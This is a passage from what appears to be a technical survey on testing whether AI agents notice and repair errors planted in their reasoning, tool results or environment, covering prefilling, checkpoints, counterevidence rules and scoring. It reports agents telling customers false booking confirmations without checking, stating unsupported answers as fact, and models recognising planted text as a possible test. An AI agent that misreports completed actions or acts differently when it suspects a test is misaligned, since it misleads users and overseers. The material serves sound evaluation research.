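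Silent recovery isn't reliable, though. On a separate set of math tasks that Qwen2.5-72B could normally solve, a wrong claim planted in its thoughts ended up in the final answer about 83% of the time. When the claim came from the user, the calculator or the memory, this happened at most 3.3% of the time.

### Why models overlook their own errors

Models fail to correct errors partly because they lack the ability, especially on hard questions. In Tsui's test, Llama 3.1 8B solved only 18% of the harder problems even when the error was in the user's message. When errors that three small models had really made were moved to the user's message, the models corrected only 4% to 11% of them. But inability can't explain why models correct 88% of planted errors in school math when the errors are in the user's message and only 18% when they are in the model's own output. It also can't explain the correct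 final answers in Chen, Su and colleagues' baseline.

Two other studies suggest that a model can partly register an error and still not repair it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its reasoning was correct. The classifier scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models rated their confidence in wrong reasoning at 4.55 out of 5, close to the 4.87 they gave to correct reasoning. Yet the researchers could not use the internal signal to fix the errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) attributes the failures of four small open models mainly to poor monitoring of their own text. Even when the models had the error's location, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

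Tsui traces the gap to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". The typical example contains 30 of these words in one large dataset written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets cut its blind spot by 76%. Part of that fall is an artifact of the formula, because the model also became worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three question sets. But its accuracy in correcting its own errors in school math rose from 2% to 36%.

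Chen, Su and colleagues put more weight on the role label. They argue that instruction tuning teaches models to respond to claims from outside, but gives them little practice in treating their own thoughts as claims they can reject. One of Tsui's experiments supports a role effect. Tsui measured how a model's internal activity differs between the user's position and the model's own, then shifted the activity toward the user's position while the model read an error in its own reply. With the strongest shift, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school math rose from 2% to 31%. A random shift of the same size raised it only to 3%.

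Chen, Su and colleagues also consider the word "Wait" incidental. In 10 of their 12 combinations, a user message beginning with "Wait" did no better than one without it. But Tsui put the word in the model's own reply, where it worked without any change of role. The word also caused almost none of the internal shift that separates the two positions, so it probably works through a different mechanism.

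The two studies also differ widely on final answers. When the error was the model's own, Tsui's models were right about 20% of the time on math, while the two large models in the other study were right at least 70% of the time. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Chen, Su and colleagues asked for an audit in a new turn, whereas Tsui's models were partway through a reply that often already contained a final answer, so they could stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of role and position in the conversation.

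Training data and role labels are therefore compatible explanations. Training probably causes the habit, and the role label is one of the cues that trigger it. Qwen3-14B, for example, can run with or without reasoning. With the same weights, it averaged 12% on its own errors without reasoning and 84% with it.

### What reasoning models do

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, generally handle planted errors better. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning they did slightly better with their own errors than with the user's. In 57 trials by Chen, Su and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 explicitly rejected the wrong claim every time, wherever it appeared. Qwen3-30B was less consistent and still gained 30 points from the memory condition with reasoning switched on.

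*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) places the error inside the model's reasoning. The experimenters open the reasoning block, insert a wrong passage and let the model continue reasoning before it answers. The models often reach the correct answer anyway. In one variant, they close the block straight after the error to test whether the model can recover without further reasoning.

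Whether reasoning models recover from errors more often than ordinary models depends on the task. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from 41% of the failures detected in their work on a set of math problems, compared with 18% for ordinary models, but ordinary models recovered more often on a logic test.

### When the interface refuses

Most of this evidence comes from open models, because a tester who runs the model can write anything into its history. Tsui notes that most closed models don't support prefilling. Anthropic supported it only with extended reasoning switched off, and has since removed it from its strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a prefilled message returns an error on both models, as it did on Claude Fable 5, and users can't switch reasoning off.

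A tester could try rewriting an earlier, finished message instead, but this too has become harder. The harness receives Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which testers can't write themselves, and sends them back with each later request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the interface now returns an error if anything before a block has changed. The company introduced this check to stop others from extracting its models' reasoning to train their own. It applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

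Users can choose to have the affected blocks removed so that the request goes through. The agent then continues without its earlier reasoning, which may change its behavior whether or not the history contains an error. For a fair comparison, the tester should remove the same blocks from the clean run. Altering a tool result before the model receives it avoids the problem, because the agent bases its reasoning on the false result from the start and nobody edits the history.

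### When the style gives it away

A model may also notice that it didn't write the planted text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that language models trained to act as assistants recognize their own output and react to it. In one experiment, the model learned that there was a 50% chance researchers had written the opening of its reply, and then had to look for signs of this, such as an abrupt change of style. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models after a conversation whether they had written all the earlier assistant text.

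If a model recognizes that it did not write the planted text, it may correct the error more readily than it would correct its own, or it may suspect a test. Asking about tampering during a recovery test would increase that suspicion, since the question suggests that something is wrong. A better precaution is to use a wrong step that the same model wrote on another attempt, as in the experiment with cut-off solutions. If the tester needs a particular error, the model can write the passage around it.

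### Corrupting the model itself

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, made models produce bad steps without writing the steps for them. Before each faulted run, they picked one of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) at random and flipped two bits in it, as a memory error in a computer chip might. The weight stayed wrong for the whole run. Any bad step that followed came from the model itself, and the environment showed its real effects.

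The experiments measured recovery on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools over several turns. Some faulted runs contained malformed tool calls, and others contained runaway output, in which the model repeats a single token (a word or part of one) until it reaches its output limit. An agent recovered if it still completed the user's task correctly.

| Model | Runs with malformed calls | Recovery | Runs with runaway output | Recovery |
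|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.0% | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.4% | 25.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0% |

Agents repaired malformed calls in two ways. Some noticed that the environment had not changed as intended and issued a corrected call. Others compared the call with the tool's required format and found the mismatch. The zeros for runaway output reflect the benchmark more than the agents, because AgentDojo ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. A harness that cut off the output and gave the agent another turn might have produced a different result.

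The method has drawbacks as a test of recovery. The tester can't choose the error, and the damaged model has to correct it, so a low recovery rate could mean poor recovery or severe damage. Malformed calls were also far more common in Qwen3.8-27B than in the closely related Qwen3.6-27B, which suggests that some of them may have had little to do with the flipped bits. In other runs, the output was fluent and well-formed but wrong, for instance because the agent misread a number or made an unjustified change to a transaction. These errors most resemble those that testers plant by prefilling, but Rubey and colleagues report recovery rates only for malformed calls and runaway output.

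## Changing the environment and resuming from a saved state

A tester can also change what the agent works on, such as a file, a database, a web page or a phone, without altering the model or its tools. If the tester moves the passenger's booking to Friday in the airline's database, every later check will show the wrong date until the agent corrects the booking.

An agent that confuses such a change with a false tool result will either act on the false result and alter a correct booking, or dismiss the real change and leave the passenger on the wrong flight.

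### Choosing the change

Testers can delete a file, edit a record, open an unexpected window or leave work half done, for instance by canceling a flight without booking its replacement. With a robot, they can move an object. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, covers changes to a repository's files, its dependencies and the state of running programs. Each change must affect the task, be discoverable by the agent, and leave at least one valid way to finish.

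The agent shouldn't always undo the change. Some of the changes in *SWE-Shift* are edits by users or collaborators, which the agent should respect. If the passenger moved her own booking to Friday, moving it back would be a mistake. An agent that finds an unexplained edit can't always tell whether the passenger made it, so it may reasonably ask her. The tester should decide beforehand whether asking counts as a success. *EnvOS* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, includes silent changes, which the agent gets no message about.

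Editing a database directly can also leave contradictory records. For example, a booking may be changed to Friday while its receipt and confirmation email still show Thursday. A tester can avoid this by making the change through the normal booking tool, which updates all three.

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which the experimenters alter a file, let the agent read it, and then restore the original. The environment is now correct and only the agent's history is wrong, so the agent can recover by rereading the file.

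### Saving and restoring a state

To compare agents fairly, the tester has to start them all from the same situation. A checkpoint makes this possible by storing the state of the environment together with the history up to that point. The procedure is roughly:

1. Run an agent to the chosen step and save the state.
2. Apply the change.
3. Restore a fresh copy for every run, and check that it matches.
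4. Give the agent a history that fits the restored state.
5. Let the agent continue, with enough steps left for a repair.

A tester can restore the state by loading a snapshot, which is a copy of the whole virtual machine, or by replaying the recorded actions from the beginning. Replay works only if the same actions always lead to the same state. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore turn off automatic updates and notification services first.

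Replaying recorded actions may not recreate an earlier state. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to restore 80 hand-checked errors on emulated Android phones, and replay failed for 15 of them, often because of something left over from earlier tasks. For example, a phone may list recently used apps first, so a recorded tap can land on a different app. The researchers rebuilt the state for those 15 by hand and saved a snapshot of each.

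A matching screenshot doesn't prove that the state was restored exactly. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hidden settings file can change while the screen looks identical. More thorough checks compare tool outputs, stored values and hashes (short fingerprints of the data), as *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) does.

Bang and colleagues replayed each successful run three times and kept it only if it succeeded every time. About 64% of their candidate starting points passed, but for one agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, only 227 of 1,277 did on the Linux tasks. This filter makes the comparison cleaner, but it also favors tasks where the computer behaves predictably, and recovery may be easier in those tasks than in ordinary work.

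Even careful restoration doesn't make runs identical. When Lim and colleagues repeated the same test four times with six models, the number of recoveries for a single model varied by as many as 7 of the 80 cases. Screens may still be loading when the agent sees them, and some checks depend on the clock.

### What the agent's history shows

If the history includes the wrong action, the agent can find the error by rereading its own steps; otherwise, it has to infer the damage from the current state. These are different tests, so a study should report which one it used.

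A checkpoint from one agent's run also has to make sense to another agent. Lim and colleagues rewrote each earlier step as a short, neutral sentence in the past tense, then put the sentences into the format that the new agent expects. They removed stated purposes, which would pass one model's plan to another, and any text that mentioned a mistake or a replay. The new agent sees no sign that another model did the earlier work or that anything is wrong. But it also loses the original reasoning, which might have explained the mistake.

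Some models can't accept a restored history. In 49 of the 5,748 runs that Dokme and colleagues analyzed, the serving software rejected the history or the model returned no message. Those runs count as failures to recover, although they don't measure recovery.

### Returning a desktop to an earlier state

*Lost in Recovery* tests whether agents that use a screen, mouse and keyboard can return to where they were before a mistake. Bang and colleagues used tasks from OSWorld, which runs on Linux, and WindowsAgentArena. They replayed a successful run to an intermediate step, then told a copy of the same model to take the work off course. In the main test, this copy usually took one step. The tested agent then continued from the altered desktop, with the wrong step in its history.

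Recovery here means restoring the earlier state. The researchers checked this by replaying the rest of the successful run from wherever the agent stopped. The agent passed if the replay completed the task and the restored screen almost exactly matched the original. The table shows how often agents passed on OSWorld at different step limits, without any instruction to recover.

| Agent | 2 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
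|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Bang and colleagues conclude that agents rarely try to recover. But three of the five agents did worse when they had more steps, perhaps because an agent that carries on with the task moves further from the saved state. Such an agent fails the test even if it would have finished the task correctly. The booking agent, for example, would fail if it moved the passenger straight from the wrong flight to the right one without first restoring her original booking. The low rates are therefore evidence that agents seldom return to the saved state, but not that they seldom repair errors.

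In a second condition, the researchers told the agent to return to the earlier state and showed it a screenshot of that state. This raised the success rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the two benchmarks. The gain was much smaller for EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, models trained specifically to operate computers. The agent learns from the instruction that something is wrong and which state to return to, so this condition tests whether it can undo a known mistake, not whether it notices one.

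The researchers also tested whether returning to an earlier state helps agents finish tasks. A separate model checked for errors and chose the step to return to, and the agent then had ten steps to restore the state at that point. The success rate on OSWorld rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. It fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B and from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. With only two runs per condition, these changes are too small to distinguish from chance.

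Poor restorations probably caused some of the losses. In one run, the restored screen showed the mouse pointer on an alignment button, and the agent clicked the button without first selecting the text. In another, a terminal window covered the font menu, but the agent scrolled as if the menu were still open. A tester who restores a checkpoint badly could cause similar failures and wrongly attribute them to the agent.

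### Going back, or supplying the next action

*AndroidFlux* tests whether returning an agent to the moment before an error helps more than leaving the error in place and supplying one good action. Lim and colleagues collected 312 cases in which one of 21 agents made its first error during an ordinary attempt at a phone task, rather than planting errors themselves. In one example from their smaller hand-checked set, an agent entered a time of 00:16:63 instead of 00:16:35.

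A language model found the errors in the larger set. When the researchers compared its labels with human ones, 90.8% of the steps it flagged were real errors, so some checkpoints probably start from the wrong step. In 147 of the 312 cases, the agent had repeated an action that had already failed or gone back and forth without progress. Such errors usually leave little to repair, so these cases mainly test whether the next agent stops the repetition.

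For each case, 18 agents continued from the step before the error and from the step after it. The difference in success rates between the two starting points is the gain from rewinding. To measure the value of a good action, the researchers left the error in place and carried out one more action before the agent took over. This was the first action from a recovery attempt that had either succeeded or failed. The difference in the agents' success rates between these two conditions is the gain from the supplied action.

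| Steps before the error | Cases | Gain from rewinding | Gain from the supplied action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 116 | 8.76 points | −1.01 points |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | 7.67 points | 7.55 points |
| 7 or more | 96 | 3.41 points | 5.86 points |

Rewinding helped most with early errors, while the supplied action helped only from the fourth step onward. Between the earliest and latest groups of errors, the difference between the two methods shifted 12.22 points in favor of the supplied action (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 20.8). Lim and colleagues suggest that a second attempt takes little work after an early mistake, whereas an agent with a long history benefits more from one correct action.

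The two gains have different baselines, however. Rewinding is compared with leaving the error alone, while supplying a good action is compared with supplying one from a failed attempt, which may have made things worse. The figures for supplying a good action also cover only 196 of the 312 cases. The first action in a successful attempt may not have been useful, since the agent may have succeeded in spite of it. The change with timing is therefore better supported than any claim that one remedy helps more than the other.

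The checkpoint before the error also serves as a control, because taking over a half-finished task may make an agent do better or worse even when nothing has gone wrong. The table shows success rates for some of the agents on the 312 cases.

| Agent | From the beginning | Just before the error | Just after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 56.7% | 40.4% | 27.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43.3% | 51.6% | 44.6% |
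| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 46.2% | 41.4% | 39.7% |
| MobileRun, using Gemini Flash 3.0 | 79.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 62.2% | 58.3% |

GUI-Owl-7B scores 29 points lower when it resumes from another agent's work containing an error than when it starts clean, but more than half of that drop comes from taking over the other agent's work, not from the error. For Gemma, the error took away about 7 points and the inherited progress added about 8, so a comparison with a clean start suggests that the error did no harm.

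MobileRun, a harness that adds planning and checking, recovered far more often than the same model without it, but it also performed far better from a clean start.

### Users and services outside the snapshot

An agent resumed from a checkpoint may say something different from the original agent, so a recorded customer reply may no longer make sense. Dokme and colleagues therefore have a language model play the customer and reply live. The simulated customer's replies can vary between runs. She might ask why her booking is on Friday in one run, which reveals the error, and not mention it in another. The tester should run each case several times and record whether the customer revealed the problem.

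A snapshot also covers only the systems the tester controls. Restoring the airline's database doesn't cancel a taxi that the agent ordered from another company in the previous run, or recall an email it sent. The next agent may then find an order that isn't in its history. Replaying the recorded actions can be worse, because each replay orders another taxi. Simulated services avoid this but are somewhat less realistic. Because of the account setup, Bang and colleagues left out tasks that needed Google Drive, so their results don't cover work stored there.

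### Step budgets

Most benchmarks stop an agent after a fixed number of steps, which can make recovery impossible. Suppose the limit is 30 and a clean run takes 24. An agent makes an error at step 16, and the checkpoint comes at step 20. Undoing the damage takes three steps, redoing steps 16 to 20 takes five, and finishing the task takes four more. The total is 32, so an agent resumed from the checkpoint will fail even if it spots the error immediately.

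Lim and colleagues give the new agent only the steps left in the original limit after the error, so it has fewer steps to repair a late error. Their rewinding comparison largely avoids this problem because the two starting points are only one step apart. On one set of tasks, Dokme and colleagues also count turns from the start of the original run, but they guarantee at least 15 more. Hu and colleagues allow up to 100 additional steps.

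Bang and colleagues give recovery a budget separate from the 50 steps for the task. This prevents false failures, but runs with recovery can use more total steps than runs without it, which could account for part of any gain. To set a fair limit, a tester can carry out a repair from the checkpoint, count the steps to the end of the task and add a margin. Reporting how many runs stopped at the limit shows whether the margin was large enough.

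## Checking that the planted error can be noticed and repaired

An agent can't recover from an error it has no way to discover, even with plenty of steps left. If the tester falsifies the late flight's landing time in every source the agent can consult, the agent will book that flight, and so would a careful human assistant. The wrong booking is therefore not evidence about how well the agent recovers from errors.

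A missed error counts against an agent only if the agent could have known about it and could have done something about it. A fair test case therefore has to meet three conditions:

- The error matters to the task.
- Counterevidence, meaning information sufficient to show that the planted claim is false, can reach the agent before it relies on the claim.
- A repair exists, and the agent has the tools, permissions and steps to carry it out.

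*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the general rule that an agent should succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability under test. A recovery test breaks that rule if the agent can't find any evidence of the planted error, because even a perfect agent would then fail.

### The error has to matter

An agent has nothing to recover from if it never uses the false value. For example, it won't use a wrong landing time for a flight that is too expensive to consider. Agents can also avoid a fault by accident.

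In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents chemistry questions and three tools: a search that turns a molecule's name into a standard code, a lookup for the molecule's properties, and a calculator. Sometimes the search returned the wrong molecule. The four models that regularly ran searches used the wrong result in only 10% to 21% of the cases that could be decided. Often they didn't need the code because they had passed the molecule's name directly to the lookup tool.

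### What counts as counterevidence

*SSCBench* sets five conditions for counterevidence. Suppose the agent asks the airline's system to move the passenger to Thursday. The injector blocks the change but returns "success", so the booking still shows Tuesday. The evidence against the false confirmation is the booking record, read after the attempted change. It meets each condition:

- Authority: the source is at least as authoritative as the one that carried the false claim. The airline's record qualifies, but the passenger's remark that she hasn't received an email does not.
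- Entity: the evidence concerns the same thing. Her husband's unchanged booking would prove nothing about hers.
- Scope: the evidence concerns the same state or request. A copy of the booking from before the attempt would show Tuesday in any case.
- Independence: the injector hasn't altered the evidence to agree with the false claim.
- Sufficiency: together with what the agent already knows about the task and its tools, the evidence is enough to contradict the claim.

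Sufficiency is the easiest condition to misjudge, because the tester knows where the error is and may see a contradiction that the agent has no grounds to infer. For example, order prices in a shop's records might match current catalog prices in every case the tester has checked. A mismatch still wouldn't prove to the agent that there is an error unless the shop's rules require the prices to match. The agent's own statements also never count as counterevidence.

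### When the evidence arrives

An agent chooses its own tool calls, so it may see the counterevidence in one run of a test case and not in another. *SSCBench* therefore records two steps in every run. T_E is the first step at which the agent's context contains all the counterevidence. T_S is the first step after the fault at which the agent uses the affected fact in a message, a tool call or a handoff to another agent. Correct and hedged uses count, so T_S also exists for agents that the fault doesn't mislead. Merely looking the fact up does not count.

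| Case | Order | With the blocked flight change |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before use | T_E < T_S | The agent reads the unchanged booking, then tells the passenger that she is on Thursday's flight |
| Late evidence | T_S < T_E | The agent tells her, then reads the booking |
| Absent evidence | T_E never comes | The agent tells her and never reads the booking |

The passenger gets the same false message each time, but only in the first case did the agent have evidence against it when it wrote to her.

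Before admitting a case, the researchers had to find at least one way of continuing from the fault that reveals the evidence against the false claim before the agent first uses that claim. This continuation could rely only on the agent's normal tools and permissions, and on details the agent could see, such as a booking number in its context. They saved it with the case as proof that the agent could find the evidence in time. A run without the planted error can't serve as proof, because it contains no false claim to refute.

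### Four faults and five models

The cases come from the airline and retail parts of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The four types of fault differ in how the agent can get the evidence.

| Fault | What the injector does | What refutes it | How the agent gets the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return date | Moves the return date of a round trip earlier | The outbound flight, since nobody can return before leaving | In the same tool result |
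| Payment source | Changes the type of payment shown | The payment's identifier, once the agent knows which type it belongs to | In the same tool result |
| Item option | Swaps an option of an ordered item for another | The product record, once the agent knows which variant the customer ordered | From a product lookup, before or after the fault |
| Blocked write | Blocks a flight change but reports success | The booking record after the attempt | Only by reading the booking again |

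The researchers drew up 602 candidate cases and checked them in a fixed order until they had 30 of each type, 120 in total. They tested DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 in the same harness. A model attempted a faulted case only if it had first solved the task without the fault. The first three models ran each case up to three times and the other two once, which gave 1,191 faulted runs. The main results use only each model's first run on each case.

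A run "adopts" the fault if the agent at some point treats the false claim as true. Using the claim only to check it doesn't count.

### What the agents did

The agent used the false confirmation in 101 of the 141 runs with a blocked flight change. In only 17 of those 101 runs had it already seen the unchanged booking. It saw the booking afterward in another 27 and never saw it in the remaining 57. The timing varied widely by model, as the table shows.

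| Model | Runs | Evidence before use | Late | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the claim in every run, so they would look equally bad in a table of adoption rates. But DeepSeek V4 Pro never reread the booking, while GPT-5.6 Terra usually reread it after using the claim. GPT-5.6 Luna always reread the booking first and adopted the claim in one run.

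These habits depend partly on the interface. In a paired check with four of the models, the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation back. Out of 115 runs, the number in which the agent read it back fell from 61 to 18, and the number in which it had evidence before use fell from 54 to zero. Adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. The models and tasks were the same, so the higher adoption rate doesn't mean that the agents had become worse at weighing evidence.

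Another check altered the booking record to agree with the false confirmation. Adoption of the false claim then rose from 47 of 56 to all 56, so the agents that had resisted it probably did so because the record contradicted it. Chance also plays a part, since timing differed between runs in 11 of the 89 combinations of model and case that were repeated.

With the other three fault types, agents often had evidence of the error and still adopted the false value. They adopted the falsified return date in all 149 runs, even though the outbound date in the same tool result showed it was impossible. They adopted the false payment type in 89 of 150 runs, again with the evidence alongside it. For item options, they adopted the false value in 15 of 25 runs when the evidence came before they used the value, and in 32 of 33 when it came late.

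The return-date result is strong evidence that these models don't reliably compare two dates unless something prompts them to. But it can't separate better agents from worse ones, since every agent failed every time. An agent could also tell from the outbound date only that the return date is wrong, not what it should be.

Agents usually dropped the false confirmation if they saw the evidence against it after accepting it, but not if they had seen the evidence beforehand. Of the 17 runs that accepted it despite earlier evidence, 14 still endorsed it at the end, compared with 1 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late. A tester who scored only the agent's final position would therefore favor agents that told the passenger first and checked later. Withdrawing the claim also doesn't repair the error, because the passenger is still booked on Tuesday's flight.

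Timing is hard to establish automatically. The study's own software, which has a definition of what counts as evidence in each case, agreed with human reviewers on the timing in 66 of 70 runs. General-purpose tools for diagnosing failed runs did much worse, and the best of them found the exact step at which an agent first relied on the false claim in only 51% of runs. One language-model judge reviewed 20 faulted runs in which the agent had not adopted the claim and wrongly reported adoption in 16 of them, perhaps because it treated the presence of the fault as evidence of adoption.

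### Failing to check and ignoring evidence

A critic could object that this is too lenient. An agent that tells a passenger her flight has changed without looking at the booking is careless, since it could have checked with one tool call.

Agents can lose accuracy by not reading the available evidence. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) studied agents that search for documents to answer questions. Some agents answered from the search results without opening a document. On those questions, a rule that rejected any answer until the agent had read something raised accuracy by 14.9 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Other agents read a relevant document and still answered wrongly. Only 11% to 13% of the wrong answers showed both problems, so fixing one will often not fix the other.

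How much an agent should check depends on the stakes and on how often the tool is wrong. A success message is normally the system's assurance that the change went through, and rereading every record after every change takes time and money. Checking is clearly worthwhile for a flight but may not be for a draft note. Testers can therefore legitimately measure failure to check, provided they report it as a failure to check. *ToolFailBench* (2026) likewise scores skipping a tool and ignoring its result as separate failures.

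For the blocked flight changes, the same 141 runs support three claims with different denominators:

| Claim | Runs to count over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The error spread | All 141 | 101 (72%) |
| The agent failed to check before using the claim | All 141 | 84 (60%) |
| The agent ignored evidence | The 57 with evidence before use | 17 (30%) |

Dividing the 17 by the 101 adoptions instead gives 17%, which is the share of adoptions that happened despite evidence, not how often agents ignore evidence they have. The latter rate, 30% overall, varies widely between models. DeepSeek Flash had evidence before use in 25 runs and accounted for at least 13 of the 17 runs in which agents ignored it, while GPT-5.6 Luna had evidence before use in 29 runs and ignored it in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never had the evidence in time, so these runs can't show whether it would have ignored it.

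The agents in the 57 runs also chose to look at the evidence, so they may be more careful than the rest. A tester who wants to compare how agents treat evidence should therefore show it to all of them, for example by returning it with the false value. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) controls the evidence this way with three agents. When the experimenters withheld a record that the agent needed before acting, the agents still acted in about half of the runs. When the experimenters instead changed a record so that it ruled out the action, the share of runs in which the agents acted fell by 54.5 to 70 percentage points from its normal level, so a visible contradiction evidently stops many actions.

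Agents also often overlook evidence of an error in ordinary failures. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the final failure. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. The evidence may have come too late to prevent the first mistake, since only 32 of the 68 runs already contained it when the error entered. A language model labeled the runs, and the study reports no human check of the labels.

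The objection is weaker when the agent has no obvious way to check. In the chemistry test, agents used a wrong value from the property lookup in 681 of the 702 cases that could be decided. Adeniji and colleagues call this "a structural limit rather than a lapse", because the agent has nothing to compare a molecule's energy with. That may be too generous to the agents, since the injector drew faults separately for each call and a second lookup would usually have returned the true value and exposed a conflict. But agents had no sign from the task that the lookup needed repeating, and they repeated it after only 2 of 718 faults.

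In the same study, agents used wrong calculator results less often when they could more easily check them. On school arithmetic, where a model can do the sum itself, three models reran between 41% and 70% of the corrupted calculations. On chemistry, with numbers such as −46.2465, no model reran any. Across all the models tested on both tasks, agents went on to use 11% of the wrong results in arithmetic and 63% in chemistry. The size of the corruption also differed between the tasks, so the direction of this difference is more certain than its magnitude.

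### A repair has to exist

An agent may notice an error and still be unable to fix it. *SSCBench* doesn't rule this out, because it only admits cases with a continuation that exposes the error, but doesn't require that continuation to complete the task. A tester who wants to measure recovery needs a separate check that a repair is possible.

The simplest approach is to design the repair along with the fault. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* gives each of its 30 tasks an alternative route to the answer. *Skill2Env* (2026) lists useful pairings: corrupted data with a valid backup, a disabled program with an equivalent one, or a lost confirmation with a way to check, before retrying, whether the operation went through.

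People can then review the cases. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents *ToolBench-X*, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks in which every faulted task is meant to keep at least one valid path to the correct answer. Reviewers revised or removed tasks that were impossible or had several plausible answers. Many failed runs succeeded when the agent was given hints about how to recover, so in those cases it could make the repair once it knew what to do. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) applies a similar rule to web tasks and drops or revises any task that a disturbance would make unsolvable.

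*ToolMaze* goes further and lists the repairs in advance. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) build each task as a graph of tool calls, group the tools that can replace one another, and work out every valid route. The fault affects whichever tool in a group the agent calls first and leaves the others working, so the agent meets the fault on any route but still has a substitute. Listing every valid repair is possible because the tasks are artificial, and nobody could do it for a real software project. The list also doesn't show that the agent can tell it needs a repair, so the check for counterevidence is still necessary.

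Faults the agent can't repair can still be useful tests if the tester decides beforehand what the agent should do. When a *ToolMaze* task has only one route and the fault blocks it permanently, stopping counts as the correct response. Dokme and colleagues label the errors in SecondChance as fixable or unfixable for a similar reason. In the flight change example, the agent might tell the passenger that the system isn't accepting changes and give her the airline's phone number. If the scorer checks only for a Thursday booking, it will mark that run as a failure to recover.

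### A checklist for admitting a test case

1. Write down the false claim, the true value and the part of the task that depends on it.
2. Identify the observation that refutes the claim, and check it against the five conditions using only what the agent can know.
3. Starting from the fault, find a sequence of normal tool calls that reveals the evidence before the agent has to use the claim. Save the sequence with the case.
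4. Carry out a repair from the same point with the agent's own tools and permissions, and check that it fits within the step limit.
5. If no repair exists, decide whether stopping, asking or reporting the problem counts as success, and tell the scorer.
6. Check that the scorer accepts every valid repair and rejects near misses, such as a corrected flight with the old taxi.
7. Confirm that the agent can solve the task in a clean run.
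8. In every faulted run, record whether the fault fired, when the evidence arrived and when the agent first used the affected fact.
9. State how many runs support each claim. If no agent saw the evidence in time, the test can't show whether agents ignore it.

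## Scoring detection, acknowledgment and repair separately

A tester who records only the success rate can miss a large change in an agent's behavior. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports that removing the written reasoning from four agents barely changed the share of faulted runs with a correct answer, from 45.6% to 45.5%. But the share that ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

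### A measure for each stage

*Tools Fail* (2024) divided the agent's job into detecting a tool's failure, finding its source and planning a recovery, but focused on detection. The measures below also cover the rest of the run. In this section, a judge is a person or language model that reads part of the run and labels it.

| Measure | What the tester records | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the agent treats something as wrong | A judge for words, a program for actions such as a repeated search |
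| Acknowledgment | Whether the agent says so openly | A judge |
| Change of course | Whether the next action differs from the one the fault affected | A program |
| Repair | Whether the agent corrects the error and the correction lasts | A program, if the environment stores the value |
| Task success | Whether the final state and the final message meet the request | A program for the state, usually a judge for the message |
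| Extra steps | Steps in the faulted run, minus the average over clean runs of the same task by the same agent | A program |

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) scored several of these stages in the same runs. They chose 167 points in recorded e-commerce workflows, such as product recommendation. At each point, they gave ten recent models the same history with a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit error. An agent that received the wrong value could get the correct one by calling the source tool again.

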